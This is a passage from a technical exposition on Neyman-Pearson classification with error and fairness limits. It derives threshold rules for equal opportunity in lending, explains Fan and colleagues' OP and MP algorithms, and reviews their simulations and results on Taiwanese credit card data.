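The same function also shows when the limits conflict. No classifier has a weighted error above $\sum_k \rho_k$, so if $G(\lambda)$ exceeds this sum for some choice of multipliers $\lambda$, the limits can't all be met. In the conflicting example, if the multipliers are 1.76 for type I errors and 1 for type II errors, a classifier that met the limits of 10% and 20% would have error rates that, times these multipliers, add up to at most 0.376. The lowest total any classifier can achieve is 0.412. Scaling up both multipliers makes this gap, and with it $G$, arbitrarily large.

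In practice, $w_k$ and $\pi_k(x)$ must be estimated, so the method guarantees that each protected error is at most $\alpha_k$ plus a term that vanishes as the sample grows. Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated data with four classes, limits of 10% on class 0 and 5% on class 3, and 5,000 correctly labelled training cases. The average errors on those two classes were 6.7% and 5.1%, and the overall error was 8.5%. As with their binary method, the class 3 average is so close to the limit that it suggests the error exceeded the limit in roughly half of the runs.

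Wrong labels do more damage when there are more than two classes. When Zhang and colleagues replaced 10% of the labels with random ones, the uncorrected method's overall error rose to 49.8%. Class 0 makes up only a tenth of the population, so about a fifth of the cases labelled class 0 belonged to other classes. Even a perfect classifier would have appeared to break the 10% limit, so the method put many cases from other classes in class 0 to meet it. With estimates of $w_k$ and $\pi_k(x)$ from the empirical likelihood method, the overall error was 8.6%.

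When several classes have error limits, ignoring label noise can break some of those limits. In an experiment on satellite images with six types of land, the error limits were 20% for damp grey soil and 10% for soil with vegetation stubble. With 20% of labels replaced at random, the uncorrected method misclassified 13.4% of the soil with stubble. It also put nearly all the land of the other four types into the two protected classes. The corrected method's errors were 8.6% for damp grey soil and 10.0% for soil with stubble.

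When the classes have a natural order, such as the severity of a disease, the limits can apply to mistakes in one direction only. Lijia Wang and colleagues (2024) developed this approach, hierarchical NP classification, for COVID-19 patients. They limit under-classification, which means putting patients in a less severe category than their true one. These limits never conflict, because a classifier that puts everyone in the most severe category meets them all.

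The classifier works down from the most severe category. It calls a patient severe if a score for severe disease exceeds a threshold $t_1$. Otherwise it compares a second score with $t_2$ to decide between moderate and healthy. The umbrella argument still applies. Held-out severe patients determine how high $t_1$ may be. Given $t_1$, a moderate patient is under-classified only if both scores fall below their thresholds, so one can set $t_2$ by counting the held-out moderate patients for whom this happens.

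The highest permitted $t_1$ isn't always best. Lowering it puts more healthy patients in the severe category, but it also catches some moderate patients at the first step. That allows a higher $t_2$, which reduces the number of healthy patients classified as moderate.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to gene activity measured in single blood cells from 864 people. It controlled the under-classification errors for every way they tried of turning the cell data into patient features. Unlike the method of Tian and Feng, it limits these errors with high probability at a given sample size, but it needs separate held-out patients for each protected category.

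## What is the best classifier when groups must have similar error rates?

The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the best rule under a single limit. Equal opportunity adds another limit, on the gap between two groups' type II errors. A rule that approves the applicants with the highest likelihood ratios may exceed this second limit. If the bank knows the distribution of the features among the defaulters and the good payers of each group, and may use an applicant's group in its decisions, a more general version of the lemma gives the form of the best rule. The next section covers estimating these distributions from data.

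### A lemma for several limits

Every approval brings the bank some gain and uses up part of each limit. Let $g_0(x)$ be the gain from approving applicants of type $x$, and let $g_1(x), \dots, g_m(x)$ be the amounts that this takes from $m$ limits $c_1, \dots, c_m$. Take a rule $\phi^*$ that puts a price $k_i$ on each limit and approves only those who are worth the total price:

$$\phi^*(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ g_0(x) > \sum_{i=1}^m k_i\, g_i(x), \qquad \phi^*(x) = 0 \ \text{ if } \ g_0(x) < \sum_{i=1}^m k_i\, g_i(x).$$

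By the generalized Neyman-Pearson lemma, if the multiplier on each limit is nonnegative and $\phi^*$ meets every limit exactly, then no rule that satisfies all the limits has a larger total gain.

The proof compares $\phi^*$ with any rival $\phi$. Where the gain exceeds the price, $\phi^*$ approves everyone, so $\phi^* - \phi$ is at least zero. Where the gain falls short, $\phi^*$ approves no one, so $\phi^* - \phi$ is at most zero. The product of $\phi^* - \phi$ and $g_0 - \sum k_i g_i$ is therefore never negative, and adding it up over all applicants gives

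$$\int \phi^* g_0 - \int \phi\, g_0 \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^m k_i \Bigl(c_i - \int \phi\, g_i\Bigr) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The last step needs non-negative multipliers. If a multiplier were negative, another rule might do better by using less of that limit, and the lemma would only compare rules that use exactly the same amount of it. The amounts $g_i$ may be negative, which means that an approval frees up part of a limit. Fairness limits rely on this, because approving a good payer from the group with more refusals narrows the gap between the groups.

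### The most accurate classifier under a fairness limit

In most of the literature, the best classifier is the one with the lowest overall error subject to a limit on disparity. It is called the fair Bayes-optimal classifier. Without that limit, the bank would approve everyone whose repayment probability is above one half.

Let $\eta_s(x)$ be the repayment probability of an applicant with features $x$ in group $s$. Approval is correct with probability $\eta_s(x)$ and refusal with probability $1-\eta_s(x)$, so the gain from approving is $2\eta_s(x) - 1$. Suppose that the unconstrained rule refuses more good payers in group $b$ than in group $a$. The gap $R_1^b - R_1^a$ is the same as the approval rate of good payers in group $a$ minus the rate in group $b$. Write $\pi_{a1}$ for the share of all applicants who are good payers in group $a$, and $\pi_{b1}$ likewise. Approving an applicant from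 group $a$ widens the gap in proportion to $\eta_a(x)/\pi_{a1}$, and approving one from group $b$ narrows it in proportion to $\eta_b(x)/\pi_{b1}$. With a price $t$ on the gap, the lemma says to approve when

$$2\eta_a(x) - 1 > \frac{t\,\eta_a(x)}{\pi_{a1}} \ \text{ in group } a, \qquad 2\eta_b(x) - 1 > -\frac{t\,\eta_b(x)}{\pi_{b1}} \ \text{ in group } b.$$

Solving for the repayment probability gives one fixed cut-off per group. At $t=0$ both cut-offs are one half. As $t$ rises, the cut-off for group $a$ goes up and the one for group $b$ goes down. The gap between the groups' error rates shrinks, but the overall error grows. The bank should therefore use the smallest $t$ that brings the gap within the limit.

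*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) applies this argument to every disparity measure that is a weighted total over the approved applicants. If the weights are linear in the repayment probability, as they are for three of the criteria in the first section, the best rule again has one cut-off per group. In the table, $\pi_a$ is the share of all applicants who belong to group $a$, and $\pi_{a0}$ is the share who belong to group $a$ and default.

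| Limit on the gap in | Cut-off on repayment probability, group $a$ | Cut-off on repayment probability, group $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| type II error (equal opportunity) | $\dfrac{1}{2 - t/\pi_{a1}}$ | $\dfrac{1}{2 + t/\pi_{b1}}$ |
| acceptance rate (demographic parity) | $\dfrac12 + \dfrac{t}{2\pi_a}$ | $\dfrac12 - \dfrac{t}{2\pi_b}$ |
| type I error (predictive equality) | $\dfrac{\pi_{a0}+t}{2\pi_{a0}+t}$ | $\dfrac{\pi_{b0}-t}{2\pi_{b0}-t}$ |

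In 2016 Hardt and colleagues proved that the best rule needs only an applicant's repayment probability and group. Any rule that uses all the features can be made to depend only on these two by replacing each applicant's features, before the rule is applied, with those of a random person from the same group with the same repayment probability. Because the outcome depends on the features only through the repayment probability, each combination of decision, outcome and group is exactly as common as before. The overall error and the disparity therefore stay the same. For equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues also showed that one cut-off per group is enough, but they gave no formula for it.

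*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) derives the form of the best rule when the bank accepts some disparity at a fixed penalty. *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for exact equal opportunity. This formula is the first row of the table, with $t$ chosen so that the two type II errors are equal. The proof assumes that repayment probabilities vary continuously and that each group has some applicants with a probability above one half. If many applicants share the same probability, the bank may have to decide the tied cases at random, as in the ordinary Neyman-Pearson lemma.

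All these cut-offs require the bank to know each applicant's group when it decides. Menon and Williamson also solved the problem for a bank that does not know the group. The cut-off then varies from applicant to applicant. For equal opportunity, it rises with the probability that a good payer with the same features belongs to group $a$. The bank therefore still treats people according to group, but it uses an estimate of their membership. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives similar applicant-by-applicant corrections for several protected attributes.

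### Limiting type I error as well

A fair Bayes-optimal classifier has no limit on its type I error. It narrows the gap partly by approving more loans in one group, so the bank may lend to many more defaulters. The NP-EO problem of Fan and colleagues prevents this by minimising the type II error subject to $R_0 \le \alpha$ and $L_1 \le \varepsilon$.

Let $f_{0,s}$ and $f_{1,s}$ be the densities of the features among the defaulters and the good payers of group $s$, and let $L_s(x) = f_{1,s}(x)/f_{0,s}(x)$. Let $p_{s|0}$ be the share of defaulters who belong to group $s$, and $p_{s|1}$ the share of good payers who do. First ignore the fairness limit. The ordinary lemma then applies to features and group taken together, and the bank should approve when

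$$L_s(x)\,\frac{p_{s|1}}{p_{s|0}} > c$$

for a single $c$ that makes the type I error equal to $\alpha$. If the resulting gap is at most $\varepsilon$, this NP oracle also solves the NP-EO problem.

Otherwise one group, say $b$, has the higher type II error, and the gap $R_1^b - R_1^a$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. Approving applicants of type $x$ in group $a$ gains good payers in proportion to $p_{a|1} f_{1,a}(x)$, uses up the type I limit in proportion to $p_{a|0} f_{0,a}(x)$ and widens the gap in proportion to $f_{1,a}(x)$. In group $b$ the terms are the same except that approval narrows the gap. With a price $k_1$ on type I error and a price $k_2$ on the gap, the generalized lemma gives

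$$L_a(x) > \frac{k_1\, p_{a|0}}{p_{a|1} - k_2} \ \text{ in group } a, \qquad L_b(x) > \frac{k_1\, p_{b|0}}{p_{b|1} + k_2} \ \text{ in group } b.$$

The bank still ranks applicants by likelihood ratio within each group, and the fairness limit changes only the cut-offs. This has the same effect as giving more weight to each refused good payer in group $b$ and correspondingly less to each one in group $a$.

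The lemma requires a rule of the right form that reaches both limits exactly, so it remains to show that some pair of cut-offs gives such a rule. Staying within both limits is trivial, because a classifier that refuses everybody makes no type I errors and, as Chzhen and colleagues note of equal opportunity, is always fair.

Fan and colleagues represent the problem as two curves in a plane, with the cut-off for group $b$ on the horizontal axis and the cut-off for group $a$ on the vertical axis. The type I error is exactly $\alpha$ along the first curve, which slopes downwards because a bank that is stricter with group $b$ can be more lenient with group $a$. The gap $R_1^b - R_1^a$ is exactly $\varepsilon$ along the second curve, which slopes upwards because refusing more good payers in group $b$ widens the gap unless the bank also refuses more in group $a$.

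The curves must cross if the likelihood ratios vary continuously. The NP oracle lies on the downward curve and has a gap above $\varepsilon$. Moving along that curve from the oracle, by raising the cut-off for group $a$ and lowering the one for group $b$, keeps the type I error at $\alpha$ and shrinks the gap. The movement ends when the bank either refuses everyone in group $a$, so that $R_1^a = 1$, or approves everyone in group $b$, so that $R_1^b = 0$. In both cases the gap is zero or negative by then. Since the gap varies continuously, it must equal $\varepsilon$ at some point along the way, and the curves cross there.

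At the crossing point, the cut-off for group $a$ is higher than in the NP oracle and the cut-off for group $b$ is lower. This requires $k_2$ to lie between 0 and $p_{a|1}$, which makes $k_1$ positive too. Both therefore have the signs the lemma requires, so the rule is the best of all those with $R_0 \le \alpha$ and $R_1^b - R_1^a \le \varepsilon$. The NP-EO problem also limits the gap in the opposite direction to $\varepsilon$. The rule meets that condition as well, so it is still the best when the condition is added.

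Like the NP oracle, the NP-EO oracle doesn't depend on how common default is, because every quantity in the problem is a rate within one class. It does depend on the make-up of each class. If $p_{a|0}$, the share of defaulters who belong to group $a$, changes, the cut-offs usually change too. The fair Bayes-optimal classifier depends on the make-up of each class and also on how common default is, because the repayment probability depends on how common default is.

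### Fan and colleagues' example

The example from the first section has means of 0 for defaulters and 4 for good payers, a variance of 1 in group $a$ and 9 in group $b$, and four equally common combinations of group and class. With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.1$, the likelihood ratios are

$$L_a(x) = e^{4x-8}, \qquad L_b(x) = e^{(4x-8)/9}.$$

Fan and colleagues mistakenly give the NP oracle as a threshold of 2.56 in both groups, and the first section repeated the mistake. Since all the group shares are one half, their own formula uses the same cut-off $c$ on the likelihood ratio in both groups. This gives each group a different threshold on the score, because the score is noisier in group $b$ and the ratio therefore changes more slowly with it. Writing $u = (\ln c)/4$, the thresholds are $2+u$ in group $a$ and $2+9u$ in group $b$. The type I error is 10% when $u$ is about 0.081, so the thresholds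 are 2.08 and 2.73.

The table compares the rules. The first two rows minimise the overall error, without and with the fairness limit.

| Rule | Threshold, group $a$ | Threshold, group $b$ | Type I error | Type II error, group $a$ | Type II error, group $b$ | Type II error, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest overall error | 2.00 | 2.00 | 13.8% | 2.3% | 25.2% | 13.8% |
| Lowest overall error with a gap of at most 10 points | 2.30 | 0.81 | 20.2% | 4.4% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
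| Common threshold of 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 10.1% | 7.5% | 31.6% | 19.5% |
| NP oracle, recomputed | 2.08 | 2.73 | 10.0% | 2.8% | 33.6% | 18.2% |
| NP-EO oracle | 3.20 | 2.53 | 10.0% | 21.2% | 31.2% | 26.2% |

At the common threshold of 2.56, the likelihood ratio is about 9.4 in group $a$ and 1.3 in group $b$. The bank is turning away people in group $a$ who are far better prospects than some it accepts in group $b$. If it lowers the threshold for group $a$ to 2.08, it accepts another 1.3% of that group's defaulters and another 4.7% of its good payers. Raising the threshold for group $b$ to 2.73 more than offsets the added defaulters, while rejecting only another 2.1% of that group's good payers.

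The NP-EO thresholds in the paper, 3.20 and 2.53, are correct, but the mistake understates the effect of the fairness limit. Measured from the true NP oracle, the bank has to reduce the gap from 31 points, not 24, to 10 points, which raises the overall type II error by 8.0 points, not 6.7.

The limit lowers group $b$'s type II error by only 2.4 points, from 33.6% to 31.2%, but raises group $a$'s by 18.5 points, from 2.8% to 21.2%. Almost all of the narrowing of the gap comes from refusing more good payers in group $a$, which invites the objection that the limit levels down.

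The two limits together cause this. Under the NP oracle the bank lends to only 1.9% of the defaulters in group $a$, so treating that group more strictly frees very little of the type I allowance for group $b$. Even if the bank refused everyone in group $a$ and used the whole allowance on group $b$, it could lend to 20% of group $b$'s defaulters and would still refuse 31.1% of its good payers. That is the lowest type II error group $b$ can have under the 10% limit, so group $a$'s has to rise to at least 21.1%.

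Without the limit on type I error, the same fairness limit has almost the opposite effect, because a bank that can accept more defaults can meet it mostly by lending more. The rule in the second row of the table lowers the cut-off on the repayment probability from 50% to 37% in group $b$ and raises it to 77% in group $a$. Group $b$'s type II error falls by 10.8 points, while group $a$'s rises by only 2.1. The bank also lends to 39% of the defaulters in group $b$, up from 25%.

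Suppose next that only a tenth of the applicants in each group would default. The NP-EO thresholds stay at 3.20 and 2.53, while the rule with the lowest overall error becomes so lenient that it refuses only 0.5% of the good payers in group $a$ and 1.0% of those in group $b$. That rule satisfies equal opportunity without any correction, but it lends to 84% of the defaulters in group $b$.

### What the prices mean

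At the NP-EO oracle, the Lagrange multipliers are about 2.5 for the limit on type I error and 0.49 for the limit on the gap. Raising $\alpha$ slightly would therefore lower the type II error by about 2.5 points for each extra point of type I error, and raising $\varepsilon$ slightly would lower it by about half a point for each extra point of gap. In the formula for the cut-offs, the weight on good payers in group $a$ drops from 0.5 to 0.01, and the weight on those in group $b$ rises to 0.99. A bank that wanted to reach the same rule by weighting the errors itself would have to treat refusing a good payer in group $b$ as nearly a hundred times as bad as refusing one in group $a$. Few people would choose that ratio directly, but it follows from two limits that both look moderate.

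With $\alpha$ kept at 10%, the overall type II error depends on the fairness limit as follows:

| Largest gap allowed | Type II error, group $a$ | Type II error, group $b$ | Type II error, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 points or more | 2.8% | 33.6% | 18.2% |
| 20 points | 11.5% | 31.5% | 21.5% |
| 10 points | 21.2% | 31.2% | 26.2% |
| 0 | 31.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% |

Each time the bank tightens the limit on the gap by the same amount, the error it is minimising rises by at least as much as it did the time before. Menon and Williamson, and later Zeng and colleagues, proved this for minimising the overall error, and the same argument applies here. If the bank tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between the best rules for two different limits, its errors are the averages of theirs, and its gap is at most the average of the two limits. This mixture therefore meets the limit halfway between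 them, so the best rule for that limit must do at least as well.

### Equalized odds needs randomness

Equal opportunity allows the two groups to have different type I errors. The NP-EO oracle lends to 0.07% of the defaulters in group $a$ and 20% of those in group $b$. Equalized odds would not allow this gap, and two fixed cut-offs would then usually not be enough.

Hardt and colleagues use ROC curves to explain why equalized odds makes a bank classify everyone as badly as the group that is hardest to classify. Each group has its own curve, and a fixed threshold corresponds to one point on it. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, but the curves may meet only at the ends, where the bank approves everyone or no one. The bank can reach points below a curve by choosing at random between two thresholds, so the best point available to both groups lies on whichever curve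 is lower.

In the example, the curve for group $b$ is lower everywhere. At a type I error of 10%, group $b$ has a type II error of 47.9%, and group $a$ must match both rates. One way is to lend to everyone in group $a$ with a score above 4.08 and to a random tenth of the rest. The bank would then refuse almost half of the good payers in group $a$ and lend at random to some of its defaulters, even though it can identify that group's defaulters almost perfectly.

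## How can an error limit and equal opportunity both be met from data?

The NP-EO oracle gives each group its own cut-off, but to calculate the two cut-offs, a bank would have to know the score distributions of defaulters and good payers in both groups. Fan and colleagues propose two algorithms that avoid estimating these distributions. Both can use scores from any trained model and choose thresholds by counting held-out cases, like the umbrella algorithm, which sets a threshold at a ranked score of held-out defaulters. The probability that the resulting classifier violates the limit on type I error, $R_0 \le \alpha$, should be at most $\delta$, and the probability that it violates the limit on disparity, $L_1 \le \varepsilon$, should be at most $\gamma$.

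### One pivot per group

The simpler algorithm is called OP, for "one pivot". A pivot is the lowest threshold that the limit on type I error permits in a group.

1. Split the defaulters and the good payers of each group into a training part and a held-out part. Train any scoring model on the training parts.
2. In each group, run the umbrella algorithm on the held-out defaulters with the limit $\alpha$ and the tolerance $\delta/2$. The threshold it returns is the group's pivot.
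3. In each group, count the held-out good payers who score at or below the pivot. Call these numbers $l_a$ and $l_b$.
4. Go through the pairs of higher thresholds, one for each group, that coincide with scores of held-out good payers. For each pair, estimate the probability that the disparity exceeds $\varepsilon$.
5. Among the pairs whose estimate is at most $\gamma$, choose the one that refuses the fewest held-out good payers.

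The guarantee on type I error follows from the second step. The overall type I error is a weighted average of the two groups' errors,

$$R_0 = p_{a|0} R_0^a + p_{b|0} R_0^b,$$

where $p_{s|0}$ is the share of defaulters who belong to group $s$. It can exceed $\alpha$ only if the error of at least one group does, and at the pivots each group's error exceeds $\alpha$ with probability at most $\delta/2$. The later steps only raise thresholds, which can only lower the type I error, however the bank picks the final pair. So $R_0$ exceeds $\alpha$ with probability at most $\delta$, for any score and any sample large enough to run the algorithm.

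Each group must now have enough held-out defaulters of its own. With $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$, the bank needs 72 in each group, whereas the plain umbrella algorithm needs 59 in total.

### Estimating the disparity

Raising a group's threshold to the $i$-th smallest score among its $n_s$ held-out good payers gives a type II error of

$$R_1^s = G_s + (1-G_s)\,B_s.$$

Here $G_s$ is the share of all the group's good payers who score at or below the pivot. $B_s$ is the share of the remaining good payers who are also refused under the higher threshold.

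The held-out good payers above the pivot are a random sample of all the good payers above it, and the new threshold is the $(i-l_s)$-th smallest of their scores. So, by the same rank argument as in the umbrella algorithm, $B_s$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $i-l_s$ and $n_s-i+1$ for any continuous distribution of the scores.

$G_s$ is fixed but unknown, and the bank knows only that $l_s$ of its $n_s$ held-out good payers fell below the pivot. Fan and colleagues treat $G_s$ as if it were normally distributed around the observed share $l_s/n_s$, with the usual variance of a sample proportion, $\frac{l_s}{n_s}\bigl(1-\frac{l_s}{n_s}\bigr)/n_s$. The bank can then calculate how often $|R_1^a - R_1^b|$ would exceed $\varepsilon$ for each pair of thresholds.

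The normal approximation is crude when very few good payers lie below the pivot. The effect is limited because such a group's threshold usually goes up a lot, and then most of the uncertainty comes from $B_s$.

With this approximation, the guarantee on disparity is weaker than the one on type I error. By the theorem for OP, the disparity exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\gamma$ plus a remainder that goes to zero as the number of held-out good payers in each group grows. This gives a bank with 200 cases little idea of how much to trust the limit.

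The two parts of the uncertainty in $R_1^s$ add up to about the variance of an ordinary sample proportion, $R_1^s(1-R_1^s)/n_s$. If both type II errors are near 50%, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the largest gap the bank may accept on its held-out data is roughly as follows.

| Held-out good payers in each group | Largest acceptable gap on the sample |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1 point |
| 500 | 4.8 points |
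| 1,000 | 6.3 points |
| 10,000 | 8.8 points |

With fewer than about 190 held-out good payers in each group, no pair of thresholds near 50% qualifies. The algorithm can still find a pair by refusing almost everybody, since the two groups have similar type II errors when it refuses nearly all good payers in both. With 100 held-out good payers in each group, it would have to refuse about 85% of them in both. The constraint depends mostly on the smaller group, so having 100 in one group and 10,000 in the other constrains the bank about as much as having 200 in each.

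A bank could also require an exact guarantee for the disparity, but it would need more data. By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, a standard bound on the distance between a sample's distribution and the population's, the measured type II errors of both groups lie within $\sqrt{\log(4/\gamma)/(2n)}$ of the population errors at every threshold at once, with probability at least $1-\gamma$. Here $n$ is the number of held-out good payers in each group. The bank could then accept any pair of thresholds whose measured gap is at most $\varepsilon$ minus twice this margin. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, no pair qualifies with fewer than about 880 good payers in each group, and with 1,000 the measured gap can be at most 0.6 percentage points.

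### Why one pivot wastes part of the limit

OP requires each group's type I error to be at most $\alpha$, although the NP-EO problem limits only the overall error. This rules out the NP-EO oracle for $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.1$ in the two-group example from the previous section, where the scores are noisier in group $b$. That oracle lends to almost none of the defaulters in group $a$ and to 20% of those in group $b$.

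Suppose the bank holds out 200 defaulters and 200 good payers in each group, with $\delta = \gamma = 0.05$. The pivot is the 189th of the 200 defaulters' scores, which on average lets through 6% of a group's defaulters. Typical pivots are 1.56 in group $a$ and 4.67 in group $b$. With these as thresholds, the bank refuses 0.7% of the good payers in group $a$ and 59% of those in group $b$. It can't lower the threshold for group $b$, so it has to raise the one for group $a$ until it refuses about 58% of the good payers there too, even though it could tell good payers and defaulters apart almost perfectly in that group.

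More data only partly solves this. With unlimited data, the pivot for group $b$ falls to 3.84, where the bank still refuses 47.9% of the group's good payers. It must then refuse at least 37.9% of the good payers in group $a$. The overall type II error is 42.9%, against 26.2% for the oracle, and the type I error is 5%, half the limit. OP therefore doesn't converge to the oracle in this example.

### Several pairs of pivots

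The second algorithm, MP for "multiple pivots", limits only the pooled type I error. It starts from many pairs of pivots, some stricter with group $a$ and more lenient with group $b$, and others the reverse. It can then allow most of the type I errors in the group where approving one defaulter lets it approve the most good payers.

Order statistics make such a trade possible. If a group's pivot is the $k$-th smallest of the scores of $n$ held-out defaulters, the group's type I error follows a $\text{Beta}(n-k+1, k)$ distribution. If the bank knows the weights, it can calculate the probability that the weighted average of the two errors exceeds $\alpha$ for any two ranks it fixes in advance.

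With 200 held-out defaulters in each group and equal weights, the bank could take the highest defaulter's score as the pivot for group $a$ and set the pivot for group $b$ so that 29 defaulters score above it. The probability that the pooled error exceeds 10% is then about 4.4%. On average, this pair of pivots lets through 15% of the defaulters in group $b$ instead of 6%. The table compares the overall type II errors after raising the threshold for group $a$ to satisfy the disparity limit.

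| Limit on type I error | 200 held-out defaulters and 200 good payers in each group | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| In each group separately, as in OP | about 58% | 42.9% |
| Pooled over both groups | about 38% | 26.2% |

The guarantee is weaker for the pooled limit. The bank has to estimate the weights $p_{a|0}$ and $p_{b|0}$ from its files, whereas OP never uses them. It also chooses among many pairs of pivots after seeing the data, and a probability calculated for a pair fixed in advance need not hold for a pair chosen this way. The theorem for MP bounds the probability of breaking the type I limit by $\delta$ plus terms that shrink exponentially as the samples grow. The probability of breaking the disparity limit is at most $\gamma$ plus a vanishing remainder, as with OP. In return for the weaker type I guarantee, Fan and colleagues can also bound MP's excess type II error.

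A bank that has few defaulters and must answer to a regulator for each breach may still prefer OP. Although it isn't designed to, OP also limits the difference between the groups' type I errors. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it keeps both errors at or below $\alpha$, so they differ by at most $\alpha$. When $\alpha = \varepsilon$, OP therefore approximately satisfies equalized odds. MP may lend to far more defaulters in one group than in the other, as the oracle does.

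### The simulation

Fan and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated data with $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = \gamma = 0.05$, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. They compared the algorithms with a cost-sensitive classifier and with FairBayes, which estimates the fair Bayes-optimal classifier.

| Method | Average type II error | Runs that broke the type I limit | Runs that broke the disparity limit |
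|---|---|---|---|
| OP | 64.8% | 0% | 5.1% |
| MP | 49.2% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| FairBayes | 13.9% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Cost-sensitive | 39.9% | 63.9% | 33.3% |

The normal approximation seems to do little harm here. Both algorithms exceeded the disparity limit in almost exactly the intended 5% of runs. The small excess could easily be due to chance, because a method with a true rate of 5% would usually exceed the limit in about 3.7% to 6.4% of 1,000 runs.

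OP never exceeded the type I error limit, although the tolerance allowed it to do so in 5% of runs. This is expected if its overall type I error stays far below 10%, as it does in the two-group example. MP used more of the allowance, and its refusal rate for good payers was 15.6 percentage points lower. It exceeded the limit in fewer than 5% of runs, so the extra terms in its guarantee were harmless in this setting.

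FairBayes refuses far fewer good payers than either algorithm, but it lends to too many defaulters in every run. It was not designed to limit type I error, so its low type II error doesn't show that MP chooses poor thresholds. The cost-sensitive classifier guarantees neither limit, and different costs would have produced a different mix of errors. Its result is still more informative than FairBayes's, because it refused only 9 percentage points fewer good payers than MP, yet broke the type I limit in almost two thirds of the runs and the disparity limit in a third.

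Fan and colleagues also consider a cruder way to meet both limits, which takes an ordinary NP classifier and replaces some of its decisions with random guesses until the groups' error rates are close enough. If the bank in the two-group example started from the NP oracle and refused a random 21% of the applicants it would have approved in group $a$, the gap would fall to 10 points and the overall type II error would be 28.6%. The NP-EO oracle reaches the same gap with an error of 26.2%. It does better because a higher threshold refuses the weakest applicants, which frees some of the type I allowance for group $b$, while random refusals affect strong and weak applicants alike. The difference of 2.4 points is modest compared with the increase in type II error that either limit causes. Applicants would probably also object more to random refusals than to a higher threshold, though a threshold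 that depends on group membership may be no easier to defend.

### Credit card records from Taiwan

The same paper applies the method to records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, about 22% of whom defaulted. It takes men and women as the two groups and sets the limits at $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, with tolerances $\delta = \gamma = 0.1$.

An ordinary random forest approved 63.3% of the defaulters (the type I error) and refused 5.8% of the good payers (the type II error). It leans towards approval because good payers are much more common in the data. Using the NP method to hold the type I error to 10% raised the type II error to 70.1%. MP, which adds the disparity limit, had the same type II error.

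Of every 1,000 clients who would repay, the forest refuses 58, while the NP classifier and MP each refuse 701. The limit on type I error accounts for nearly all of the 643 additional refusals, and the fairness limit adds none visible in the averages. The high refusal rate mainly reflects that the records don't predict default very well. Approving a random 10% of clients would refuse 90% of those who would repay, and using the forest's scores lowers that by only 20 percentage points.

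The fairness limit raised the type II error only slightly because there was little disparity to remove. NP classification alone broke the 5-point limit in 45.6% of the runs, so the typical gap must have been close to 5 points, and a small shift in the two thresholds was enough to bring it safely below. MP cut the violation rate to 4.7%, less than half of the 10% tolerance. In the two-group example, where the gap had to shrink from 31 points to 10, the same kind of limit raised the overall type II error by 8 points. The Taiwan result is therefore no reason to expect that equal opportunity can be met elsewhere with so small an increase in error.

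MP broke the type I limit in 11.7% of the runs, slightly more than the intended 10%. This could be due to the extra terms in its guarantee or to noise from measuring the errors on a test sample. The excess is small, but a bank that needs a strict limit should probably set MP's tolerance lower than the one it wants, or use OP.

### More groups, other models and equalized odds

Fan and colleagues extend the method to more than two groups and test it in a simulation with three. The principle is the same, except that the disparity is now the largest gap between any two groups. Adding groups requires more data and a longer search. If the bank divides the tolerance on type I error equally among three groups, each group needs 80 held-out defaulters at the usual 5% levels. With 200 held-out good payers in each group, there are up to 40,000 pairs of thresholds to search for two groups and up to 8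 million triples for three.

Holding out data leaves small groups with less data for training, and one proposed direction for future work is to use models based on linear discriminant analysis. Wang, Xia and their co-authors (2024) built such classifiers for the NP problem without a fairness constraint, and these need no held-out sample. They prove a central limit theorem for the error from estimating the covariance matrix, which gives the margin that the threshold needs. In principle the idea carries over to the disparity limit, because each group's type II error depends on the same kinds of estimates. The guarantee would then hold only if the features are normally distributed, and this is hardest to check in small groups, where avoiding held-out data matters most.

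*Shift-adjusted* methods are another option for groups with little data. *Shift-adjusted Neyman-Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* addresses the problem that a classifier built on one population can do disproportionate harm to under-represented groups in another. It adapts the decision rule to the new population using a small unlabelled sample, and aims to control errors equitably across populations. The user therefore doesn't have to collect labelled cases from the new population, which can take years in early cancer detection. However, the method relies on a semi-parametric model to link the populations, so its error control also depends on how accurate that model is.

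Fan and colleagues' other proposed extension, equalized odds, would change the comparison between their two algorithms. If the groups must have the same type I error, a limit on the pooled error also limits each group's error, so OP's limit on each group is no longer stricter. In the two-group example with no tolerated gap in type II error, OP with unlimited data refuses 47.9% of the good payers in each group, the best any rule can achieve under exact equalized odds.

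Methods for equalized odds already exist, though without an NP limit. Zeng and colleagues extend their fair Bayes-optimal rules to equalized odds. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention*, make each group's ROC curve concave by mixing thresholds at random, then look for the best error rates that all groups can reach. They adjust a trained classifier to those rates while changing as few decisions as possible in expectation. An NP limit could be added by restricting the search to points with a type I error of at most $\alpha$. However, the error rates come from estimated curves, so the bank would again need a safety margin for sampling error. *FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) provides finite-sample guarantees for both equalized odds and equal opportunity, but it maximises accuracy and sets no separate limit on the type I error.

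## Which other ways of setting group thresholds carry guarantees?

FaiREE, by Li and colleagues, takes a trained model and chooses one threshold per group from the scores of held-out cases, as OP does. Unlike OP and MP, it guarantees the limit on disparity at any sample size and for any distribution of the scores.

### An exact test for each pair of thresholds

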